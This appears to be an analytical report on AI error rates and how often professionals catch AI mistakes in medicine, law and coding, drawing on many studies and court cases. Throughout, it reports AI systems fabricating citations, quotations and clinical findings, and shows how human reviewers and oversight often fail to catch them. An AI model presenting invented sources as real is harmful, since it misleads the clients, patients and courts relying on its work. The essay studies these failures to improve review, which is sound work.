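In KlinikeBench, GPT-6 Astra asked about 88% of the topics that clinicians required and got 87% of the diagnoses right, but it did everything required in only 24% of cases. This figure was much lower because one omission was enough to fail a case, and the typical case required four questions and five actions, such as looking up a record or ordering a test.

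The other terms in the net value formula have to use the same unit as the error rate, p. If p is the share of briefs with at least one error, the catch rate is the share of those briefs that the reviewer corrects completely, and the review cost is the cost of checking a whole brief. Combining an error rate of 26% per brief with the few minutes it takes to check one citation would be a mistake.

### Severity and clustering

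*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm errors in AI medical advice could do. Its 100 cases were based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. A panel of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by their potential benefit or harm to the patient, and an AI grader compared each system's advice with those ratings. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Giving no advice would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The 101 generalist physicians who worked on the same cases without AI scored lower than the leading models.

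These figures are more useful to an employer than the share of answers with any fault, but they measure only potential harm. A doctor who received incomplete advice might well order the missing test anyway.

Errors also cluster, sometimes on kinds of question that a law firm can identify before anyone reads the AI's answer. In the Indian test, ChatGPT got 8% of the questions on established contract law wrong but 30% of those on rules that a 2018 statute had changed. The 30% is rough because it comes from only ten questions. In the Vals comparison, scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

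The products' own confidence ratings were much less useful for finding errors. John and colleagues asked each product to rate its confidence out of ten. Meta AI rated its confidence at nine or ten on all 19 of its wrong answers, and ChatGPT did so on four of its seven. The prompt told the products to answer like a Supreme Court judge, which may have made them sound more certain.

AI errors also cluster in cases that a reviewer would probably get wrong. In eight cases in the Polish study, all five AI systems gave the wrong first diagnosis, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case was also wrong.

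### Why a firm's own error rate may differ

Test questions are usually tidier than real work, which makes AI look more accurate than it is. Sadowski and Chudziak inserted contradictions into their tax cases, such as a married couple who filed both jointly and separately. For that case, GPT-5 mini returned $6,621, the right answer to the original question, without mentioning the contradiction. The four models that did best on the clean cases returned the original answer for 63% to 76% of the contradictory ones, although their instructions allowed them to decline. Brodeur and colleagues warn that clinicians had cleaned up many of the written cases in their study. Wu and colleagues found that every model did worse when physicians changed details that should not have affected the advice.

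Other features of tests make AI look less accurate. Wu and colleagues found their grader very strict, because it often counted an action as omitted when the advice had only implied it. They used cases that a primary care doctor had found puzzling enough to send to a specialist, so the error rate on routine visits could be lower. Vals allowed no follow-up questions, although a lawyer would normally ask some.

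The error rate that matters to a reviewer is also the one that remains after any automated checks. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked the same models to look for contradictions instead of calculating the tax, the four best flagged 75% to 83% of them. Using that check to block answers reduced accuracy on clean cases by at most about five percentage points. A firm should therefore measure p on the outputs that reach its reviewers, by having someone competent grade a random sample. Proving that the rate is very low requires a large sample.

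### Which errors have fallen fastest

Fang and colleagues ran three generations of OpenAI models through the same cases: GPT-4o from 2024, GPT-5.4 from earlier in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 33.6% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Required topics not asked about | 20.5% | 26.5% | 12.0% |
| Cases with a required action missing | 87.1% | 46.8% | 60.7% |

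From GPT-4o to Astra, wrong diagnoses fell by 63%, missed topics by 41% and cases with a missing action by 30%. Omissions also fell less steadily, as Astra diagnosed better than GPT-5.4 but left out a required action more often. The limit on turns may explain some of this, since Astra completed 36% of a sample of 50 cases without the limit and 28% with it.

Other tests of AI in medicine suggest that omissions are now the larger problem. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. In *IatroBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 had an average harm score of 1.13 for what it left out and 0.09 for what it wrongly advised, although another AI model assigned the scores. Brodeur and colleagues found that the early version of o1 was clearly better than GPT-4 at diagnosing difficult published cases, but not significantly better at including the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor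 must not miss.

It is harder to say how quickly fabrications have declined, because none of these tests counts them across several generations of a model. Some fabrications remain, such as the seven-day notice period that Perplexity invented in the Indian test, where the statute requires 30 days. Counts of fabricated citations in court filings don't measure the decline either, because they can rise as more lawyers use AI, even if each model fabricates less.

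## How often do professionals catch an AI's wrong judgements?

After the error rate, the next quantity in the formula is the catch rate. In published experiments, doctors, radiologists and programmers corrected between about a fifth and two thirds of an AI's wrong judgements. These were errors a person could also have made, such as a wrong diagnosis or a miscalculated bill. (Invented sources are a separate problem.)

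### Measuring a catch rate

Researchers usually measure how often professionals catch an AI's errors by planting mistakes in some of a batch of AI outputs and giving reviewers the whole batch without telling them which outputs are wrong. They then divide the number of planted mistakes that reviewers corrected by the number planted.

A firm can't work out how often its reviewers catch the AI's errors from its ordinary records, because these show what reviewers changed but not what they missed. Suppose reviewers changed 50 of 1,000 outputs, and 30 of those changes corrected a real error. The catch rate was 75% if the AI made 40 errors in total and 10% if it made 300, but the records would look the same either way. If reviewers start making fewer changes, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading closely. To estimate how many errors reviewers missed, the firm would have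 to regrade a random sample of the outputs they accepted.

Hospitals have mostly not measured how often clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI that writes clinical notes, points out that studies of these tools in use have concentrated on time and workload and do not measure whether clinicians catch errors in the notes.

Seeding has weaknesses too. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and people who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than they do at work. Even with 100 independent planted errors, the margin of error on the catch rate can be about ten percentage points either way.

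### Missed errors in messages and code

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors each review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, with a serious error planted in four of them, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One draft had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

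PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the wrong drafts on average, a catch rate of about 33%. Only one doctor corrected all four wrong drafts. In the running example, lowering the catch rate from 60% to 33% would raise the break-even error rate from 4.8% to about 8.5%.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the draft unedited. So for each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in. A hospital that judged review by the number of edited drafts would have thought its doctors were far more effective reviewers than they were. Among the doctors, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The study was a small simulation, and its catch rate is an average over only four errors.

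Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar catch rate when 36 people supervised a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself. Each person did six short tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They corrected 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%. Most participants rated themselves intermediate Python programmers, so the results may not apply to professional developers.

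Few of the misses came from a failure to check anything. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected the other two defects in other ways. The largest loss came between the first and second stages, where people reran an example they already had or asked the agent to "check" its code. A check is useful only if an error would change its result. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then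 be zero.

The participants' confidence barely distinguished good reviews from bad ones. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 79% of the defects they failed to correct. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people corrected one defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they corrected. An employer might therefore learn something about the quality of a review by asking the reviewer how thoroughly she checked and comparing the answer with her usual rating.

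The catch rate also varied widely between errors, around the average of 39%. Participants corrected 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. A different choice of defects could easily have produced an average of 20% or 60%.

### Noticing that the AI has become unreliable

A reviewer who notices that an AI has stopped working properly can do more good than one who corrects a single output, because she can have the AI fixed or withdrawn. A randomised study of 48 physicians, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026), tested whether they would notice such a malfunction. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises the results.

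In one study, physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI, and the researchers reduced its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Because the AI was always wrong in the last block, physicians could be right only by disagreeing with it, so the 58% is in effect the rate at which they caught its errors. If the choice was simply between normal and abnormal, guessing would have caught 50%. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block, but the physicians still did not reliably override the AI.

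Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Many must therefore have rejected some of its wrong answers without concluding that it was failing.

The study tested one skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Real systems rarely drop from 90% to 0%, although a gradual decline would presumably be harder to notice. Neely doubts that a credit officer or junior lawyer approving an agent's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. That seems reasonable, but the study did not test it.

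In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians more direct evidence that an AI was wrong. In two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect on both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

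| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

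In the first experiment, physicians made the AI's labels look right by following them. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them received the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare treated patients under one label with treated patients under the other. The physicians' average rating of the drug was almost exactly right for the "less sensitive" group but too high for the "highly sensitive" group.

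This can't explain the results of the second experiment. Patients under both labels recovered 70% of the time whatever the physician did, but the physicians still thought that the drug worked and that it worked better for the patients the AI had picked out.

The physicians in these experiments judged a pattern over many patients instead of correcting individual outputs, so the results do not give a catch rate. The physicians also knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that following a system that looks established may be sensible in those circumstances. The effectiveness ratings are harder to defend, because the physicians had seen the evidence against them. In the first experiment, the researchers found no sign that physicians who were enthusiastic about AI followed the labels more than sceptics did.

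### Colleagues' errors as a baseline

People also miss each other's errors, so a low catch rate for AI output doesn't necessarily mean that AI errors are unusually hard to find. In the mammography experiment, the same radiologists checked first readings by an AI and by other radiologists. They caught 48% of the errors overall, and their catch rate was about twice as high for the AI's errors as for their colleagues'. So they caught more than 48% of the AI's errors and between about 24% and 48% of their colleagues'.

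The comparison does not support the idea that professionals check colleagues' judgements carefully but accept an AI's uncritically. It also does not prove that people are generally better at catching AI errors than colleagues' errors, because the AI's false alarms may have been easier to dismiss.

Factory inspectors probably catch a larger share of errors than either, if Juran's estimate that full inspection finds about 87% of defects is right. An inspector can usually compare a part with a specification, but a doctor checking a diagnosis has no such standard.

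### What raises the catch rate

Access to the source material seems to matter most for errors that look plausible. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts containing one wrong figure, such as one for another company or an outdated period. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no source lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and 100% with nine. People may search less systematically, but they also can't tell from a fluent sentence alone that its figure is for the wrong year.

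Better access to relevant passages can also save time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether requests for a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who has not responded, met the legal requirements. An assistant that cited the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and reduced the time they spent by 24% to 34%. They were checking court filings, so the result may not apply to checking AI drafts.

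Omissions are harder to check for. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that a reviewer can find a missing authority only by redoing the research. The patient-message study seems to contradict this, because the doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The difference may be that the doctors were answering a patient's message, and an experienced doctor could recognise the warning signs in it. A lawyer reading a brief has no equivalent clue to a case the AI never found.

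People in the coding study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect. On the tasks they corrected, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking. But the study did not give some participants more time than others, so an employer can't conclude from it that doubling review time would double the catch rate.

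Experts catch more errors than beginners but still miss many. In the coding study, beginners corrected 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports a similar pattern among 27 radiologists shown mammogram ratings that they believed came from an AI. When the rating was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced readers 25% and very experienced readers 46%. When it was correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time. The radiologists saw the ratings while making their own decisions, rather than reviewing finished reports. A 2004 study of older software, cited in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), found that experienced physicians failed to overrule 33% to 48%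 of wrong advice on mammograms.

Feedback may help if it is explicit. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed, and the catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did not check more often, but more of their checks were relevant and they were better at recognising what the results meant. Practice may account for part of the improvement. The physicians in the drug experiments received feedback after every patient but learned much less from it, perhaps because no single recovery showed that a label was wrong. This suggests that firms would do better to tell reviewers which errors they missed than to expect them to learn from outcomes.

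Showing the AI's reasoning is a less promising remedy. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a misleading answer did no better after also seeing the model's reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce deference to AI and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

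The evidence conflicts most on whether reviewers should form their own view before seeing the AI's. Researchers interviewed in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first, which would seem to favour deciding first. But in the heart-sound study, the group that decided first was less accurate in the final block (52%) than the group that saw the AI's answer first (65%).

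The two results are compatible, because a person can defer less to an AI and still give the wrong answer. The mismatched cues in the final block may have led physicians to poor first judgements, which they then kept. The study had only 48 physicians, so the 13-point gap could also be partly chance. Deciding first takes more of the reviewer's time, so an employer would need better evidence that it catches more errors before paying for it.

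## Can professionals spot fabricated citations and findings?

Professionals can usually detect a fabricated citation by looking it up, but they often miss it if they only read it. A fabrication is a nonexistent source, quotation, figure or finding that an AI presents as real. People rarely invent sources by accident, so the experience that helps a professional catch a colleague's wrong diagnosis may be of little use in spotting fabrications.

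### Missing warning signs and independent reviewers

People who check their colleagues' work learn to recognize the signs of mistakes. A junior lawyer in a hurry may leave a case name half typed, or write awkwardly about an area of law she doesn't know, so her supervisor knows where to look. An AI can write an invented citation as fluently as a genuine one, so the supervisor gets no such warning.

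Fabricated citations can look convincing in both law and medicine. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who collects court cases involving AI fabrications, points out that legal citations always have the same format, which makes it easy for an AI to generate false ones. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit in *The Lancet*, which found fabricated references that suited the paper's topic, credited real researchers and had plausible dates. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references the auditors checked were fabricated, and all 18 closely matched its narrow surgical subject.

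Fabrications sometimes have recognisable signs. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, for computer science references. About half of the 331,809 references were invalid, and the share rose from 28% among those dated 2000 to 99% among those dated 2025. A reviewer could have learned to distrust recent references, but that lesson would soon have been out of date. In an analysis that has not been peer reviewed, the newest models rarely or never invented academic sources, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a *Nature* report on the analysis.

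One could also argue that people should be good at catching fabrications, because they don't share the AI's weaknesses. *GhostCite* asked the same 13 models to judge whether each of 100 references was valid, and half were. The models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing, even though they could search online. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another test, in which human experts read an excerpt and identified the paper it cited 70% of the time. Leading models did so 4% to 18% of the time, and AI agents with search tools 35%. That test dates from 2024, so the gap may well be smaller now.

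Because fabricated citations lack warning signs, a reviewer can miss them if she only reads them to see whether they make sense. Her independence from the AI helps when she looks a citation up in a record that the AI did not write. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the court and opposing counsel questioned several citations in a brief, and the lawyers who filed it submitted copies of the opinions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that ChatGPT had generated those copies too.

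### Reading a citation and looking it up

In *Schlichter v. Kennedy*, a lawyer named Grotke filed four false citations. Each looked normal on the page and had the name of a real case, but the rest of the citation was completely wrong. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's "Repeated Claims That the Spurious Citations Resulted from Clerical Errors"* (2025) reproduces the appeals court's reasoning. A search by volume and page would have shown that there was no such case, and a search by name would have led to a real case that did not support Grotke's point.

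Legal expertise can't replace that search, because no lawyer knows every case. Suppose a brief cites 60 cases, one of them invented, and a specialist recognises 40 of the real ones. Of the 20 she doesn't recognise, 19 are real, so her not recognising a case is weak evidence that the AI invented it. Her knowledge still saves her 40 searches, provided she recognised the whole citation each time and not only a familiar name.

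Familiar names can mislead an expert. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, describes a reference with a real title and venue whose listed authors were all wrong but all prominent in the field. A specialist is more likely than a beginner to know such names and so may be more easily reassured by them, although the study did not test this.

A quick lookup can also miss a fabricated citation. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, describes a reference to a machine-learning paper whose link leads to a real paper with a different title and authors. Someone who checked only that the link worked would have approved it. To catch the error, a reviewer has to compare the title, authors, venue and year with the record. Hiltzik (2025), in *AI 'hallucinations' are a growing problem for the legal profession*, reports that the law firm Latham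 & Watkins missed this kind of error in 2025. It filed an expert's statement in which Anthropic's Claude had given a cited paper the wrong title and authors.

Failing to find a source does not prove that it is fake. *GhostCite* used software to check 2.2 million references in published papers and flagged 2,530 as possibly invalid. People then searched for these by hand and found that 1,301 were valid, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and only the remaining 29% were invalid. A reviewer who deleted every reference missing from one database would therefore remove many genuine ones.

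Experience may help most by teaching people to look citations up at all. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they checked AI citations against legal databases. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their checking at an average of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The students rated themselves, and people who check more will also find more fabrications, so the survey can't show that finding fabrications made them check more.

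### Fabrications in court filings

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which the use of AI was never confirmed. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that it contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, had broken down a slightly earlier version:

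| | Cases on October 12, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide | 2,184 |
| United States | 1,492 |
| US cases involving people who represented themselves | 885 |
| US cases involving lawyers | 587 |

The American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in US cases, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

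The number of cases worldwide has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI. Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. His total grew by 150 between October 10 and late November, but by then he had logged only 117 cases for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions seem to belong to earlier quarters.

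None of these figures can give a catch rate, because the database contains only fabrications that lawyers didn't catch before filing and that somebody later noticed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI Hallucinations* (2026) adds that many fabrications in filings probably go unnoticed, that courts don't mention many of those they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find.

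Even a complete list of fabrications that escaped review would not be enough to calculate the share that lawyers catch. If the 587 American cases involving lawyers were every such filing, they could be what remained after lawyers caught 99% of about 58,700 drafts containing fabrications, or 10% of about 650.

Sullivan & Cromwell's bankruptcy motion still contained about 42 inaccuracies after a citation review, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*.

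That review missed apparent human mistakes as well as the AI's, so the fluency of the AI's writing was probably not the main problem. Looking up the non-existent sources would have exposed them, so the reviewers presumably either skipped those citations or checked only their form. Sullivan & Cromwell later rechecked all its filings in the matter and found no other errors that it believed came from AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*.

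A reviewer can also spot a fabrication but fail to remove it. In a Louisiana personal injury case that The Straits Times describes, a law clerk noticed invented quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that did not appear in the original rulings or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

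### Fabrications in research and consulting

Academic peer review provides many examples of experts who read a paper and did not notice its fabricated references. GPTZero, a company that makes AI detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them. Between three and five expert reviewers had read each paper. Ansari sorted the citations by what was wrong with them:

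| Problem | Citations | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is invented | 66 | Searching for the title |
| Real and invented details are mixed | 27 | Comparing every detail with the record |
| The identifier belongs to another paper | 4 | Comparing the linked paper with the citation |
| The AI left a template unfinished | 2 | Reading the citation |
| The title is plausible but does not exist | 1 | Searching for the title |

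One of the unfinished templates listed the author as "Firstname Lastname", an error anyone could spot without a database or expertise. The reviewers evidently either did not read that reference or did nothing about it.

Ansari instead argues that reviewers miss fabrications because each one combines several deceptive features, such as a plausible title and a working link. All 100 citations had at least two such features, but Ansari's method assigned each citation a primary and a secondary problem, which largely guaranteed that result. The study also did not observe what reviewers did, and the simpler explanation is that they rarely checked references.

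Reviewers' own accounts support this. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 reviewers for leading conferences. The reviewers concentrated on the few citations that mattered most to a paper's argument and tended to skip background references if the surrounding text seemed reasonable. Several blamed a lack of time, and one considered checking the literature mainly the author's job. Another said that without deep knowledge of the field, 90% of citations "can't be verified". Checking whether a source supports a claim does require such knowledge, but anyone can check whether the source exists. In the *GhostCite* survey of 30 reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one.

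Peer review is therefore a poor guide to what a professional would catch if her task were to check citations. The NeurIPS count also leaves out any fabrications that reviewers found in papers they rejected, or that authors corrected before publication. Like the court cases, it shows how many errors got through, but not what share of all errors they made up.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found fabricated references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 among 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, or about one in 24,000. It counted a reference as fabricated only if its title appeared in none of four databases, so it would have missed references that combined a real title with invented authors.

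Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, had studied AI for 15 years. He began the audit after an AI tool inserted a false citation into one of his own papers. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that the citation passed several layers of peer review before one editor noticed it. This shows that a reader can catch a fabrication, although the article doesn't explain how the editor did so.

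Fabrications can be expensive for consultants too. Ansari reports that Deloitte Australia refunded A$98,000 after fabricated citations were found in a report it had written for the government. Yuvaraj, in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, calls the refund partial and the errors allegedly AI-generated. The refund gives a rough minimum for L, the cost of an escaped error, in a report of this kind. It excludes damage to Deloitte's reputation and any harm from decisions based on the report.

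### Invented findings in medical notes

When an AI drafts a consultation note, it may record an examination that never took place or a symptom the patient never mentioned. A reviewer cannot look up either in a public database. The closest substitute is to compare the note with a recording or transcript of the consultation, or to ask the patient.

The doctor who saw the patient has an advantage over a lawyer checking an invented case, because she was at the consultation. But she may review the note hours later, after seeing many other patients. An invented normal finding, such as clear lungs, would sound right because it is true of most patients. A colleague who reads the note the next day has no memory of the consultation to check it against, and may skip an examination because the note records it as done.

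Checking for an invented finding in an AI's report on a scan takes much more work than finding out whether a court case exists. The radiologist has the image and can look for the abnormality, but doing so thoroughly amounts to reading the scan herself.

Little is known about how often clinicians catch invented findings. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, the planted errors were mainly bad or outdated advice and missed warning signs rather than invented findings. A hospital could measure its own catch rate by planting findings that contradict the transcript. It would also have to measure the share of notes that contain an invented finding, because that share can be much higher than the share of invented sentences, as with citations in a brief.

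Fabricated references can also affect patients. In the *Lancet* audit, review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than that of other papers, and clinical guideline writers often rely on reviews. A doctor following a guideline is unlikely to look up its references, so she depends on checks that editors and peer reviewers should have made.

### Errors that a simple lookup does not find

A reviewer may look up a citation, find that the source exists and still miss that it does not support the claim. People made this mistake long before they used AI. Fang, Xu and colleagues describe a short letter from 1980, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received narcotic drugs. Publications have since cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that the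 letter covered only hospital patients.

To find an error like this, the reviewer has to read the source and understand its limits, which requires access to the full text. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes a benchmark of 6,350 citations that misrepresented their sources. Verification was almost always accurate when the source was freely available, but only 66% to 80% accurate when it was behind a paywall. A lawyer or analyst who reads only an abstract will probably have similar trouble.

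Finding the source is also not enough to catch a plausible wrong figure. If an analyst's draft gives last year's revenue as this year's, the number may appear in the document the draft cites, so the reviewer has to check which company, period and unit it refers to. Domain knowledge helps her notice a profit margin that is impossible for a supermarket, but not one that is wrong by half a percentage point.

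Omissions are even harder to spot, because there is nothing on the page to look up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. A lawyer who knows the client and the case might notice, but someone who knows only the draft would have to go back through the earlier filings.

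The table below ranks these errors roughly from easiest to hardest to find. It builds on a shorter list of legal errors by Hicks of the non-profit Free Law Project.

| Error | Example | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished template | "Firstname Lastname" as the author | Read the reference |
| Source that does not exist | An invented court case | Look it up |
| Real source with false details | A real paper with the wrong authors | Look it up and compare every detail |
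| False quotation | Words that no judge wrote | Open the source and search for the words |
| Decision no longer in force | A real case that a later court overturned | Look it up in a citator, a database that tracks later rulings |
| Plausible wrong figure | Last year's revenue given as this year's | Find the figure and check what it refers to |
| Source that does not support the claim | A study of hospital patients cited for home use | Read the source with knowledge of the subject |
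| Invented clinical finding | A lung examination that never took place | Check a recording, or recall the consultation |
| Omission | A strong argument that the AI left out | Know the case well, or redo the work |

A doctor with a searchable transcript of the consultation could check an invented clinical finding almost as easily as a quotation. If she had no transcript and didn't remember the consultation, she might have to examine the patient again.

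The kinds of error an AI makes can therefore change a reviewer's catch rate even if she works exactly as before. If a reviewer checks only whether each cited source exists, and the errors have the same mix as in the American court cases, she would catch the fabricated citations, which are about 54% of all errors. If a better model then made 90% fewer fabricated citations but just as many false quotations and misrepresentations, she would catch only about 10% of the errors. The total number of errors would fall by about half, but the number she catches would fall by 90%.

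## Do reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer?

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as those errors become rarer. The best evidence comes from people who search images for tumours or weapons, who miss a larger share of them when few images contain one. Economic models suggest the same would happen in AI review even if reviewers' eyesight and attention were perfect, because each check is less likely to be worth the time it takes. The catch rate c in the net value formula would then fall along with the error rate p, instead of staying at 60% as in the running example.

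### Rare targets in images

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

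For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. During that time, about 1% of the images there showed cancer. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the later session.

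The two conditions differed in more than the number of cancers. In the later session, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, so it is unlikely to explain why they did better.

People demand stronger evidence when targets are rare, so they miss a larger share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, considers this an important but partial explanation for the higher miss rate. In the mammography study, false alarms fell from 27% to 20% when cancers were rare, although that difference could be due to chance.

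Fewer false alarms can make up for a lower catch rate. Suppose reviewers had the same catch rate (c) and false override rate (f) as in the mammography results. When errors were common, c would be 88% and f would be 27%. When errors were rare, c would be 70% and f would be 20%, so reviewers would miss more than twice the share of errors. But if all mistakes were equally harmful and review time didn't matter, the AI error rate below which review stops being worthwhile would only fall from 23% to 22%.

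Inattention probably contributes too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. *The optimal use of computer aided detection* credits Fleck and Mitroff with another explanation, that people get so used to answering "nothing there" that they give that answer by mistake. A reviewer who has approved 200 drafts in a row could easily approve a faulty one the same way.

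The effect may be much stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency.

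These results suggest that the frequency of each kind of error matters as well as the overall error rate. An AI that gets 1% of its outputs wrong might make ten kinds of mistake, each in one output in 1,000. A reviewer could stay alert to errors in general and still have almost no practice at spotting any one kind. However, the players were not professionals, and nobody's health depended on the result.

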